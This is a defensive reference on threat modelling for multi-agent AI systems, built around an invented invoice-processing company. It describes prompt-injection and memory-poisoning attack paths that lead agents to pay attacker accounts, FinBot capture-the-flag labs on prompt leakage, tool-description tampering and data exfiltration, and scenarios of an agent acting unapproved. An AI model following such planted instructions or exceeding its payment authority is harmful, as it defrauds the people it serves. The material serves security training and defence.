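The method gives each loss its highest impact rating, whatever the cause. Damage to the database records is rated moderate if accidental and high if deliberate, so the faulty command gets the high rating even though it is an accident. With the moderate rating, it would score 4 by default and 2 with read-only access, instead of 6 and 3. A team that wants to compare accidents with attacks should keep the two ratings separate.

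The case involves a single agent. Van hamme and colleagues say that MATRA may need extensions to model attacks that spread between agents.

### OWASP's severity score for agents

OWASP has a scoring system called AIVSS, which has reached version 0.8. It starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and raises the score according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

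- *B* is the flaw's score under CVSS version 4.0.
- *F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification.
- *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known.
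- *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

Suppose the company gives Checker's trust in vendor notes a CVSS score of 6.0 and a factor total of 6. With *T* at 0.97, the result is 8.3, which counts as high. Strong mitigation would lower it to 5.6, which is medium.

OWASP warns against averaging the scores, because they show only order, and advises treating scores in the same severity band as equal. Its ten example flaws have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, which cover all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high, so following the advice leaves only two groups to rank. OWASP says the adjustment can significantly reorder findings, but only one pair changes places in these examples.

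The formula also gives high scores to trivial flaws. The example that starts at 2.1 ends at 7.1, and with the same factors a flaw of severity zero would score 6.3, so the score mainly reflects the agent. OWASP sensibly concludes that in such cases the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because repairing the flaw alone would barely change the score.

OWASP set the 33% limit on the benefit of mitigation by consensus and intends to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. A greater difficulty for the invoice company is that AIVSS scores one flaw at a time, while the company's worst scenarios combine several steps that are unremarkable on their own.

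### The arithmetic of an attack tree

With probabilities, the team can calculate how much a control on one step helps and how the danger grows with repeated attempts, which grades don't show. If steps are independent and all must succeed, the team multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent paths is enough, and they succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

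The figures in this table are invented. In each attempt, the attacker emails a false notice of a new bank account, followed by an invoice with a hidden sentence.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reader copies the hidden sentence into its report: 0.3 | Orchestrator believes it and skips the check: 0.4 | Payer pays the attacker's account: 0.5 | 0.06 |
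| Memory | Reader stores the false account in a vendor note: 0.2 | Checker accepts the note as proof: 0.5 | Payer pays the attacker's account: 0.3 | 0.03 |

The chance that at least one path works is 1 − (0.94 × 0.97), or about 0.088. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.912⁵⁰, or about 0.99. An attacker who can keep sending invoices is therefore almost certain to succeed eventually, even though each attempt has less than a one in ten chance of working.

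The team can also multiply 0.088 by 50 to get the expected number of thefts, about 4.4. At $4,000 each, the expected loss is roughly $17,600. The company can compare this figure with a different kind of loss, such as when it loses a discount by paying late.

### When failures are not independent

Reader, Orchestrator and Payer may all run on the same language model, so a sentence that deceives one is more likely to deceive the next. If the team measured success rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in three separate tests, the chance that all three steps succeed could be anything up to 0.3, the smallest of the three rates and five times the calculated 0.06.

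The remedy is to test each step on the previous step's actual output. The team gives Orchestrator only the reports into which Reader copied the hidden sentence. Orchestrator's failure rate on these reports is the chance that it fails given that Reader has failed, and multiplying such figures is correct whether or not the steps are independent. MATRA cautiously gives a scenario the grade of its least likely objective, which amounts to assuming that the objectives succeed together.

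The two paths also share steps, since both begin with Reader and end with Payer, but this matters less. If the figures for the whole paths are right, the chance that at least one works is between 0.06 and 0.09, however closely the paths are linked.

Dependence between attempts makes a much bigger difference. Suppose success depends entirely on a fixed setting, such as whether the bank accepts new payees from Payer. Fifty attempts would then all succeed or all fail, so the chance of any theft would stay at 0.088 instead of rising to 0.99. The expected number of thefts would still be 4.4, but the company would most likely lose no payments, with a 0.088 chance of losing all 50. The real chance of any theft is probably somewhere between 0.088 and 0.99. Since a real attacker also learns from failures, the company should plan for the higher figure.

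Adding reviewers can give a company false confidence if the reviewers' failures are correlated. Suppose three agents inspect every invoice and each misses 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attack 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, all three miss it 20% of the time, so the two extra agents add cost but catch no more attacks.

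Even a modest overlap in the reviewers' mistakes removes most of the benefit. If 5% of attacks deceive every copy of the model and the remaining mistakes are independent, the three reviewers together miss about 5.4% of attacks, nearly seven times as many as if all their mistakes were independent.

A team can measure the overlap by giving all three reviewers the same 200 hostile invoices and counting those they all miss. The count would be about two if the reviewers' errors were independent and about 40 if they were identical. Using different models may reduce the overlap, but it doesn't help against a false vendor note that all three accept as evidence.

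### Choosing a defence by the step it cuts

Each defence reduces the probability of particular steps, so the team can add it to the attack tree and recalculate. The next table compares three possible defences, again with invented figures.

| Defence | Direct path | Memory path | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| A filter cuts Reader's copying of hidden sentences from 0.3 to 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.036 | 0.84 |
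| Checker can no longer read vendor notes | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Payer can pay only accounts registered by a person | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.36 |

The filter is very effective, but it leaves the memory path open. Cutting Checker off from the notes closes the memory path but leaves the direct path open. The rule about registered accounts does more than either because both paths end with a payment. It lowers the probabilities of the last steps from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.03. They stay above zero because somebody could still deceive the person who registers accounts.

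A chance of 0.36 over 50 attempts is still uncomfortably high. The company could also limit the number of attempts, for example with an alert whenever the account on an invoice differs from the vendor records. If the alert led someone to block the attacker after ten attempts, the chance of a theft would fall to about 0.09. The alert does not make any step less likely to succeed, so a team that looks only for ways to block steps might overlook it. Paul and Nandy's results also support combining defences of different kinds.

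### Defences a model must obey and defences outside it

Two defences can cut the same step and still differ in what happens when an attacker deceives the model:

| Step | Defence that depends on a model | Defence enforced outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader passes on a hidden sentence | An instruction to ignore commands in invoices | Code that accepts only fixed fields from Reader |
| Checker trusts a vendor note | An instruction to prefer the vendor records | No permission to read the notes |
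| Payer pays a false account | An instruction to pay only known vendors | A payment service that rejects unregistered accounts |

The instructions in the middle column are easy to add and may stop many attacks, but the model also reads the attacker's text and may follow that instead. A second model that inspects messages belongs in the same column, because an attacker can deceive it too. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 Top 10 therefore advises against relying on instructions alone to control who may do what. The project's leaders want developers to build systems so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks," according to Help Net Security.

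Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a rule for deciding where a person must step in. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an agent that works without human approval may have at most two of the three parts of the "lethal trifecta". The invoice company should apply the rule to connected agents as a group, since Checker and Messenger together have all three parts, though neither does alone.

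A rule can be wrong even if it is enforced. The same article describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor, which ran commands on an approved list without asking the user. An attacker who tampered with the environment where the commands ran could make a harmless one, such as a request to list versions of the code, do something hostile. The list made the attack easier because it gave the user no chance to object.

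The list of registered accounts could fail in a similar way. If the supplier registration form can add accounts directly to the list, an attacker can register first and then send the invoice. If the payment service checks only the vendor's name, a false account number will pass. The company therefore has to protect the list at least as carefully as it protects Payer, and the service has to check the exact account number against the list.

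OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide for builders and defenders, gives current guidance on controls for both single agents and systems of several. It covers design, access rights, suppliers' components, testing and the protection of running agents. A team can check its plan against these areas to find gaps. At the invoice company, the fixed message fields are part of the design, the rule about registered accounts limits access, and the alert protects the running system. The company's plan does not yet cover suppliers' components, although the operator of Payer's payment server can rewrite the descriptions that Payer's model reads.

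### Turning scenarios into tests

To turn a scenario into a test, the team adds a pass condition and a number of runs. The pass condition should be based on what happened, such as whether an order reached the bank's test service, rather than on an agent's report, which may be wrong.

To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 independent runs without a success, because the upper limit on the rate after *n* such runs is about 3/*n*. One success in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

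| Scenario | Test | Pass condition | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | Send 30 different hostile invoices, ten times each | Orchestrator never orders a payment before Checker has reported | 300 |
| Vendor note | Plant a false note and send a matching invoice | Checker reports a mismatch every time | 100 |
| Unregistered account | Replace Payer with a program that sends hostile payment orders | The payment service rejects all of them | One for each kind of order |
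| Split payment | Send a genuine $14,000 invoice while the approver is away | Payments without approval never total more than $10,000 | 60 |
| Ordinary work | Send genuine invoices, some from new vendors | The company pays at least 198 of 200 correctly and on time | 200 |

The test of the payment service needs few runs because ordinary code handles the same order the same way each time. But the orders need to vary, for example by including account numbers with extra spaces, two orders at the same moment, or a registered account under another vendor's name. Replacing Payer with a hostile program also applies Dantuluri and Sundi's strict test of delegated authority.

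For the tests that involve a model, the team needs many runs and many different texts. Three hundred runs of one invoice would show precisely how often that invoice succeeds as an attack, but almost nothing about how often a different one would. The testers should also revise the invoices that fail, as an attacker would. The 3/*n* rule does not cover texts that the testers have not written, so a pass is evidence only that the system resists attackers with about the same skill and patience as the testers.

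The last test guards against a defence that works by stopping the business. A Payer that refuses every invoice would pass all the others.

Test results can replace the guesses in the attack tree. If Checker accepted the false note in 20 of the 100 runs, it would fail the test, and the team could lower its estimate for that step from 0.5 to 0.2. The estimate for the whole memory path would then fall from 0.03 to 0.012. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that data from attack tests could improve MATRA's ratings too.

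### When to reopen the threat model

OWASP describes threat modelling as an ongoing process that evolves with the system. In practice, a team needs a list of changes that send it back to work. Leath and Huang name four that developers make routinely: adding a tool, editing an agent's standing instructions, installing somebody else's plugin and switching to a new kind of memory. The invoice company might use this list:

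- an agent gains a tool, a permission, a data source or a partner
- someone changes an agent's model, instructions or memory
- a supplier updates a tool, a library or a server that an agent uses
- the company changes a limit, a target or the people who approve payments
- a test fails, an incident occurs or a new kind of attack becomes public
- an assumption in the threat model turns out to be false

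Updates from suppliers are on the list because they may add malicious code to software that a company has already approved. Help Net Security reports that the developer of one malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, published fifteen clean versions before adding a single line that stole data. In March 2026, a version of the widely used library LiteLLM with a backdoor was available for three hours, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. A company can protect itself from such a brief release by installing only versions that it has already checked.

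The list is too long for the team to meet after every change. Of the 53 agent projects in an OWASP survey, seven release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. The company can instead run its tests automatically at each update and have the team meet only when a test fails or the map gains an arrow. Leath and Huang also let their scanner block any code change that introduces a critical threat. That works for threats the scanner recognises, but someone still has to notice changes made outside the code. If the finance department raises the approval limit from $10,000 to $25,000, for example, a thief can take more than twice as much with one invoice.

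## Which exercises teach threat modelling for agents, and do they work?

The invoice company will have to reopen its threat model often, so it needs several people who can do the work. Card games, worksheets, hacking competitions and simulated incidents all offer practice, but in different skills. With the false vendor note, the skills would be:

- finding a flaw in a design, by looking at the map of the system and noticing that Checker trusts notes that an outsider can influence
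- exploiting a flaw, by sending an email that makes Reader store a false account number
- responding to an incident, by learning that $4,000 has gone to an unfamiliar account, stopping further payments and working out which notes are false

Hacking competitions, incident response and design review require different skills, so someone who is good at one may be poor at another. A competition player knows that the system has a flaw, and often what kind it is, while an incident responder knows that something has gone wrong. A person reviewing a design has neither hint and must also decide when to stop looking.

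| Format | What participants start with | What they produce | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | A diagram and cards that describe attacks | A list of threats | Finding |
| Guided practice | A system and a worksheet | A short threat model | Finding |
| Capture-the-flag | A running system with deliberate flaws | Successful attacks | Exploiting |
| Tabletop exercise | News of a simulated incident | Decisions about what to do | Responding |

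### Card games

OWASP's card game, Cornucopia, derives from Elevation of Privilege, which Shostack designed at Microsoft. The older game came out in 2010 and is modelled on Spades, according to *Elevation of Privilege game*, a training page from the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The game's six suits are the six STRIDE categories.

*EoP Cards* describes a game for three to six players, who draw a diagram of their system before they deal. The player with the 3 of Tampering starts, and the others follow suit if they can. Each player reads out the threat on their card and tries to link it to the diagram. Players earn a point for making a link and a point for winning the round. The highest card of the suit led wins unless someone has played an Elevation of Privilege card, which beats every other suit.

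Cornucopia, first released in 2013, adapts this game for developers of web applications. In the order of play that OWASP suggests, a round works like this:

1. Before the first round, the group removes cards that are irrelevant to its system and deals the rest equally.
2. A player chooses a card and describes how the attack on it could happen in this system.
3. The other players decide whether the description convinces them. If it does, the player earns a point.
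4. The next players do the same, with cards of the same suit if they have any.
5. The winner of the round earns another point and leads the next one.

After the game, the group records each valid threat and acts on it. *OWASP Cornucopia Ecommerce Website Edition*, a page from Agile Stationery, which sells the cards, recommends that someone who isn't playing take notes. It also advises beginners to leave out the aces and jokers and to practise on a fictional application.

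Sydseter's *Introducing a OWASP Game for threat modeling Agentic AI, Cloud, Devops, Frontend* describes the 2026 Companion Edition, which adds six suits, on agentic AI, large language models, cloud services, software delivery, frontends and automated threats. A group can add one to the main deck or use it to replace an existing suit. Adrian Sroka created the agentic AI suit and linked its threats to STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, among others, so players can look up a threat after the game.

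Here is a possible round on the invoice system, with three invented cards:

| Player | Card | Threat on the card | The player's argument | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6 of Agentic AI | An attacker plants a false fact in an agent's memory | An email makes Reader store a false bank account, which Checker later trusts | 1 |
| Manager | 9 of Agentic AI | An attacker makes an agent run hostile code | None, because no agent in the system runs code | 0 |
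| Accountant | Jack of Cornucopia | An attacker uses a normal feature for an unintended purpose | A thief registers as a supplier through the company's own form | 2 |

The accountant has no agentic AI card left, so she or he plays a trump and wins the round. The manager's card earns nothing, but the team can add "no agent runs code" to the assumptions in its threat model.

Players practise connecting a known kind of attack to a particular design, which many people find hard even after reading a catalogue. They get less practice at thinking of attacks that no card describes. The scoring also depends on persuasion, so if everyone else wrongly believes that Checker ignores the vendor notes, the engineer's correct argument earns no points. And because players consider one card at a time, they may not follow an attack through several agents. A group could correct this by adding a rule, such as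 an extra point for naming every arrow on the attacker's path.

Admincontrol, the software company where Sydseter works, has used Cornucopia since 2023. In anonymous surveys, its staff rated the sessions on average 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.7 for relevance to their jobs. These scores matter to a company that wants people to keep playing, but satisfied players may still miss most of the threats.

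Admincontrol's records of how long tasks took to resolve are more informative. Tasks from short, frequent sessions took about three months on average, while some from the large annual sessions took nearly three years. Sydseter concludes that large sessions leave a company with problems it never fixes. The figures show that a threat can go unfixed long after it is found, but they don't prove that shorter sessions are better, because the annual sessions may have raised harder problems.

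### Guided practice

MAESTRO's *Quickstart* is a worksheet for producing a first threat model in 30 minutes. Its worked example is a system that processes invoices. The team goes through five steps:

1. Describe the system's purpose, users, data, regulations and importance (5 minutes).
2. Assign its components to MAESTRO's seven layers (5 minutes).
3. Group the components by how far the team trusts them, and mark where data passes between groups (5 minutes).
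4. Choose the two or three most relevant threats in each layer from a checklist (10 minutes).
5. For each serious threat, name one control that would prevent it and one that would detect it (5 minutes).

The team should finish with 10 to 15 threats, which the guide describes as a starting point and not a complete threat model. The fourth step is too short to produce a complete one, since it allows about 22 seconds for each of the 27 threats on the checklist. In that time the team has to decide whether the threat is relevant and, if it is, write down the attacker, the path, the impact and the severity.

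For a system of several agents, the choice of layers is a bigger problem than the time. The guide advises teams to concentrate on the models, the agent frameworks, the infrastructure and the security controls. That leaves out the agent ecosystem, the layer where the invoice agents deal with each other. The checklist for that layer covers false identities, people who trust an AI system too much, and compromised outside systems, but not hostile instructions that one agent passes to another. The cross-layer list at the end includes the confused deputy and trust failures that spread, so a team that works with several agents would do well to start there.

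A university course can give students more time. *AI Attacker vs. AI Defender*, a four-week unit of the course CSEC 602, includes a threat modelling lab on a multi-agent system from the previous unit. The lab has five parts:

1. Students draw the architecture, with each agent's inputs, tools, permissions and data flows.
2. They build a matrix of agents against ATLAS techniques and rate the likelihood and impact of each relevant combination from 1 to 5.
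3. They examine six possible areas of weakness: input validation, permissions, memory, tools, communication between agents, and the flow of sensitive data.
4. They sort the risks by likelihood and impact and pick the top ten.
5. They produce an annotated diagram, a register of risks, and an account of each top risk that covers how an attacker would exploit it, why it is hard to detect and how to reduce it.

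The third part deals directly with interaction between agents. Students consider whether one agent can impersonate another, and whether an agent that can read a secret file could get another agent to email that file, which is the weakness Checker and Messenger have together.

However, the matrix needs updating because the unit lists 11 ATLAS tactics, five fewer than the current version. It leaves out Lateral Movement, so students may overlook attacks that spread between agents. Students also estimate likelihood without running any attacks, so their ratings from 1 to 5 are guesses. An instructor could have them test two or three of their highest-rated risks on the system and compare the results with their estimates.

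### Capture-the-flag with FinBot

In a capture-the-flag exercise, players attack a deliberately vulnerable system and earn points for the flaws they exploit. FinBot, created by Helen Oakley and Allie Howe, is OWASP's version for AI agents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after an insecure web shop that OWASP provides for training. FinBot first focused on attacks that manipulate an agent's goals. The version described in the project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* also has challenges on misusing tools, bypassing policies, stealing data, gaining extra privileges and executing hostile code.

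FinBot imitates a platform where vendors register and submit invoices, a setting close to the invoice company's. Its six agents are an orchestrator and five specialists, which handle new vendors, invoices, fraud and compliance, payments, and communication. The agents use MCP servers for documents, payments, email, system operations and tax calculations.

Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026), in *OWASP FinBot Lab*, lay out a workshop of two 90-minute sessions with six labs:

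| Lab | What the player achieves | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice agent reveals its confidential approval rules | The description on an invoice goes straight into the agent's prompt |
| 2 | The agent approves a large invoice from a vendor with a low trust rating | Claims of urgency and authority in the description influence the decision |
| 3 | A chat assistant deletes another vendor's file | The website checks who owns a file, but the assistant's tool doesn't |
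| 4 | An agent sends vendors' tax and bank details to an outsider | The player has altered the description of the agent's email tool |
| 5 | An agent runs a harmful command | A vendor's assistant has system tools that it should never have |
| 6 | The player blocks the approval of an invoice | Code outside the agent inspects each tool call before it happens |

In lab 2, the player submits an invoice with a plain description, which the agent rejects, and then one for the same amount from the same vendor with a more persuasive description, which the agent approves. This is a memorable lesson in how wording affects a model. But an agent's decisions can vary between identical runs, so a careful player would submit each version several times before attributing the approval to the wording. Players who rely on brute force lose half their points, which encourages them to learn how the agent makes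 decisions.

The trace of an attack, the record of what the agents did, can teach more than the final result. In lab 4, an administrator makes an innocent request to tell vendors about a payment holiday. The agent fetches the vendors' details, sends the email and then passes the data to an outside address. A player who reads these three tool calls in order can see where the agent departed from the request and look for the text that caused it. This habit of tracing an effect back to something an attacker controlled also helps in threat modelling.

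Oakley and Modalavalasa argue that every attack in the first five labs appears as a tool call, so a guard that checks tool calls can catch it. This is less clear for lab 1, where the secret rules leak through the agent's summary of its task. A guard would catch this leak only if the agent used a tool to save the summary and the guard read its contents. The rule that players set up in lab 6 is also crude, since it blocks all approvals, even of genuine invoices. Players learn where to put a control but get little practice in deciding what it should allow. A bonus exercise goes further, with a guard that looks for personal data.

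The workshop teaches fairly little about how FinBot's six agents affect each other. Its labs cover five of the ten risks in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Poisoned memory and cascading failures are bonus topics, and no lab covers insecure communication between agents. An instructor who wants to teach interaction could build a lab on the platform's shared context, through which a malicious vendor's data can reach the administrator's agents and even other vendors.

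A player can complete all six labs without finding a design flaw, because each lab's title and instructions reveal what to attack. Exploiting flaws probably still helps people learn to find them, since an engineer who has watched an agent follow instructions in an invoice is less likely to assume that it won't happen. Players could practise finding flaws directly by starting with only a diagram of FinBot and writing down the attacks they expect, then logging in to test their predictions.

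### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which a team works through a simulated incident. A facilitator introduces new information, called injects, such as a news report or a worried email from a customer. The team decides how to respond to each inject, usually without using a real system.

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. CISA reported that more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. They worked through an incident in a system that used AI and discussed how to share information about it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* provides the scenario for other organisations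 to use. In a second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for handling such incidents together.

Both exercises were about cooperation between organisations after an attack. They could reveal, for example, that a company doesn't know whom to call, but their stated goals don't include finding flaws in an AI system's design.

More recent scenarios deal with agents directly. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a free scenario from a consultancy, an AI support agent at a small software company starts changing the records of 19 customers. Its credential gives it access to every customer and should have expired after 90 days, but nobody had put it on the list for renewal. The team must act before knowing whether the agent is malfunctioning, someone is using its stolen credential, or a customer has tricked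 it.

In Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), many agents, all from outside, visit the websites that a small agency runs for its clients. An account that nobody remembers approving changes the settings of a tool that fetches web pages, and an unknown account leaves odd notes on another site. All the sites share one platform, so the team has to work out whether the events are connected and whether any client's data has leaked.

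Uncertainty about the cause can also divide the people who have to respond. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed a cyberattack that might have come from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or some other source, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on who they thought was responsible. The invoice company would face a smaller version of this problem. If a thief has deceived Payer, blocking the thief's account may be enough for the moment, but if Payer is splitting payments on its own, the company has to stop Payer.

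### Rapid threat models as a source of scenarios

Many organisations write tabletop scenarios separately from their threat models. Hui and Watkins (2025), in *How rapid threat models inject more reality into tabletops*, suggest using one to produce the other. They are consultants at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and their rapid threat model is a workshop of two to four hours for a small group. It includes the lead developer or architect, someone responsible for infrastructure and a security specialist, and a person from the business can help too. The agenda has three parts:

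- The group limits the scope to one feature, data flow or application (15 to 30 minutes).
- It identifies what most needs protection, draws the architecture and trust boundaries, and thinks of credible threats (60 to 90 minutes).
- It ranks the threats, selects the three to five most plausible and worrying scenarios, and notes possible defences (30 to 60 minutes).

A threat model describes an attack in order, from the first step to the loss. In a tabletop exercise, the team starts when somebody notices a problem and has to work out what happened before. The facilitator can therefore use the attack path as the hidden story and turn the evidence left by each step into injects. In the vendor-note scenario, the path starts with a false email, but the exercise might start when an accountant asks what a $4,000 payment was for.

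Hui and Watkins recommend doing both while a product is still in development, when design changes are easier. Their example is a planned customer loyalty portal. The group finds about a dozen threats and chooses two for the exercise: a login bypass and a compromised service account that could expose the database. The group may discover during the discussion that nobody knows who can switch off that account, a gap that a diagram rarely shows.

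People who attend both sessions practise finding flaws and then responding to them. If the security specialist prepares the threat model alone, everyone else practises only responding. The approach is sensible, but Hui and Watkins give no results from teams that have used it, and Mandiant sells help with both activities.

Even a realistic scenario can waste time if nobody knows its purpose. Brian Donohue, a security researcher interviewed in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, thinks many teams end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable outcome. Another practitioner, Howard Foard of Booz Allen, begins by asking clients why they want an exercise. For the invoice company, "find out whether the accounts department can stop Payer within ten minutes" would be a better answer than "practise for an AI incident", because everyone could see whether the team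 had succeeded.

### Do people learn from these exercises?

There is little direct evidence that these exercises work, even in ordinary cybersecurity. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 academic papers, selected from 140, about educational team exercises in computing or industrial systems. Only three dealt with assessing the people involved. One was about facilitators' mistakes, and in another, observers and facilitators gave trainees an unstructured assessment afterwards. Only the third proposed a structured method, in which observers rate qualities such as timeliness and accuracy as trainees observe, interpret, decide and act.

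Six of the 14 papers evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported a specific research method for doing so. The search ended in July 2023, before most work on AI agents. One of the exercises resembled threat modelling, because participants drew how information and work flowed through an organisation affected by an incident.

*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 further exercises that the same research group ran between October 2024 and March 2026. They used INJECT, an open-source web platform that delivers injects and records what each team does. The group counted 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates, but the number of different people is probably lower, since four exercises for cybersecurity students each had between 109 and 113 trainees over two years and may have involved the same class.

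The researchers drew 24 lessons from questionnaires and from focus groups with eight instructors. They report better engagement, better collaboration and faster feedback than with traditional teaching. These findings are mostly the impressions of participants and instructors, and students can enjoy an exercise without learning much from it. The platform's logs are more objective and record, for example, how long each team took to reach a milestone, but a team that does well in one scenario may still struggle in the next.

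Two of the 25 exercises introduced a total of 56 students to threat modelling for maritime security. Both ran without an instructor, which can be a disadvantage. Vykopal and colleagues found that discussion exercises lose their value when no facilitator is there to bring out disagreement or slow a hasty consensus. A group looking for threats can easily agree too soon that it has found them all.

Anwar and Liu (2025) tested what participants knew after playing *AgentBnB*, a browser version of Backdoors & Breaches, which is a card game about responding to cyberattacks. In AgentBnB, one person plays with AI teammates and can ask an AI tutor for hints. Four graduate students played for about an hour each and then answered three multiple-choice questions. All four got all three right.

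This is a ceiling effect, in which everyone gets the highest mark and the test can't distinguish people who learned a lot from people who learned nothing. The questions were also easy. For example, one asked which stage of an attack comes first, and the options included "Initial Compromise". There was no comparison group, and the students took no test beforehand, so they may have known the answers already. Anwar and Liu had defined success as a measurable gain between surveys before and after the game, which they couldn't measure with only a survey afterwards. They acknowledge these limits and plan to add harder questions and a test before play.

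The students said they would be more likely to use AgentBnB (4.25 on a five-point scale) than the physical cards (2.25). But the survey asked them to imagine preparing alone for a job interview and described the card game as one for groups with a human facilitator, so the cards were bound to look less useful. One of the four students also failed an attention check.

None of these studies measured whether an exercise makes people better at finding threats in a system of several agents. AgentBnB uses AI agents as teammates but trains incident response. The threat modelling exercises on INJECT concerned ships and ports. For Cornucopia, Sydseter reports satisfaction and the time taken to fix problems.

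To test an exercise, researchers could give trainees a multi-agent design with planted flaws, run the exercise, and then give them a different design of similar difficulty. The researchers could score both attempts on precision and recall, as in the student study of STRIDE. A comparison group would spend the same time reading OWASP's catalogue of agent threats, because people may improve just by doing the task twice. Another test a few months later would show whether any improvement lasts.

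The invoice company could try this itself, but the result for a single team would mean little. Suppose each design has ten planted flaws, and the team finds four before the exercise and six after. A team that learned nothing and had an even chance of finding each flaw both times would still find at least two more flaws after the exercise in about a quarter of cases. If ten teams together went from 40 flaws out of 100 to 60, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large only about three times in a thousand, provided the two designs were equally hard.

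## How would a team run a half-day exercise?

In one morning, six to eight people can look for flaws in the invoice system, turn one into an attack scenario and respond to the resulting incident. The plan below is an illustration that combines methods from this reference, and nobody has tested it. Its length is in line with NIST's 2006 *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, which gives two to eight hours as typical for a tabletop exercise, and with CISA's first exercise on an AI incident, which took four hours.

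### Goals, people and preparation

ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, tells planners to settle what they want to achieve, who should achieve it and how they will measure success. In this exercise, each team should:

- find at least four of the eight attack paths in a prepared key, including one through the vendor notes
- write a scenario with a condition for every step
- decide, before the first inject, whether to stop Payer, and name the person who can do it
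- name the step that each proposed defence makes harder

The target of four paths is a guess, which the company should adjust after the first session.

ENISA also warns against trying to test everything, and recommends testing two or three critical processes per exercise. This exercise covers payments, vendor notes and outgoing emails. It leaves out the company's servers and software libraries, and the facilitator should say so at the start.

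Teams of three worked best in the exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran. Two people may think too much alike, and some members of larger groups contribute less. Six participants can form two teams of three, and eight can form two teams of three and one pair. Each team needs someone who knows the software and, if possible, someone who knows how the company pays its suppliers. The person who approves large payments should take part, but the finance director can wait for a later session, since NIST advises that senior managers and operational staff practise separately at first.

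Two more people, a facilitator and an observer, run the exercise without playing. The observer writes down decisions, times and open questions. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells evaluators not to prompt players or answer for them, and ENISA wants observers to stay silent even when players make mistakes. An engineer who built the system may find it hard to stay silent and would be more useful as a player.

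The materials are simple:

- a one-page description of the invoice system, which mentions the supplier registration form and Payer's instruction to pay on the day an invoice arrives
- large sheets of paper and pens in two colours
- the eight-field scenario template
- a threat catalogue, which stays in an envelope at first
- three inject cards
- the finished map, the key and the scoring guide, for the facilitator and observer only

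NIST finds short scenarios more effective because participants often spend their time dissecting long ones. But the description must mention everything the answer key depends on. For example, a team can't find the path through the registration form if it doesn't know the form exists. PentesterLab's *Tabletop Exercises For Appsec Teams* (2025), from a company that sells security training, also recommends working without laptops, so that people talk instead of searching for answers.

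Published advice on preparation time varies widely. NIST suggests at least one month for a simple exercise. ENISA starts from six months and adds the length in days, times the complexity, times the number of stakeholder groups, divided by the planners' experience. For half a day, low complexity (2), one group and novice planners (1), that gives 6 + (0.5 × 2 × 1)/1 = 7 months. ENISA's worked examples are national exercises, and seven months seems excessive for eight colleagues around a table, so this timetable follows NIST:

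| When | Task |
|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Agree the goals and date with managers, and invite the participants |
| Three weeks before | Write the description, map, key and injects |
| Two weeks before | Hold a dry run with two colleagues who will not take part |
| One week before | Send the participants the description |

According to NIST, people may forget the material if they receive it much earlier, and may not read it if they receive it later. The dry run should show whether a team can finish in time. For the invoice exercise, it also tests the answer key, because the two colleagues may find a valid path that the planners missed. *From Paper to Platform* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2024) describes three runs of an 80-to-90-minute exercise, each with a dry run beforehand.

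### The four hours

| Time | Part | Task | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:20 | Briefing | Learn the goals, the rules and the system | Everyone can say what each agent does |
| 9:20–10:05 | Mapping | Draw the components, arrows and trust boundaries | One map per team |
| 10:05–10:45 | Finding threats | Trace paths forwards from outsiders and backwards from losses | A list of threats, each with its path |
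| 10:45–11:30 | Writing a scenario | Turn one threat into a full scenario | A completed template |
| 11:30–12:15 | Playing the incident | Respond to an opening report and three injects | A record of decisions and reasons |
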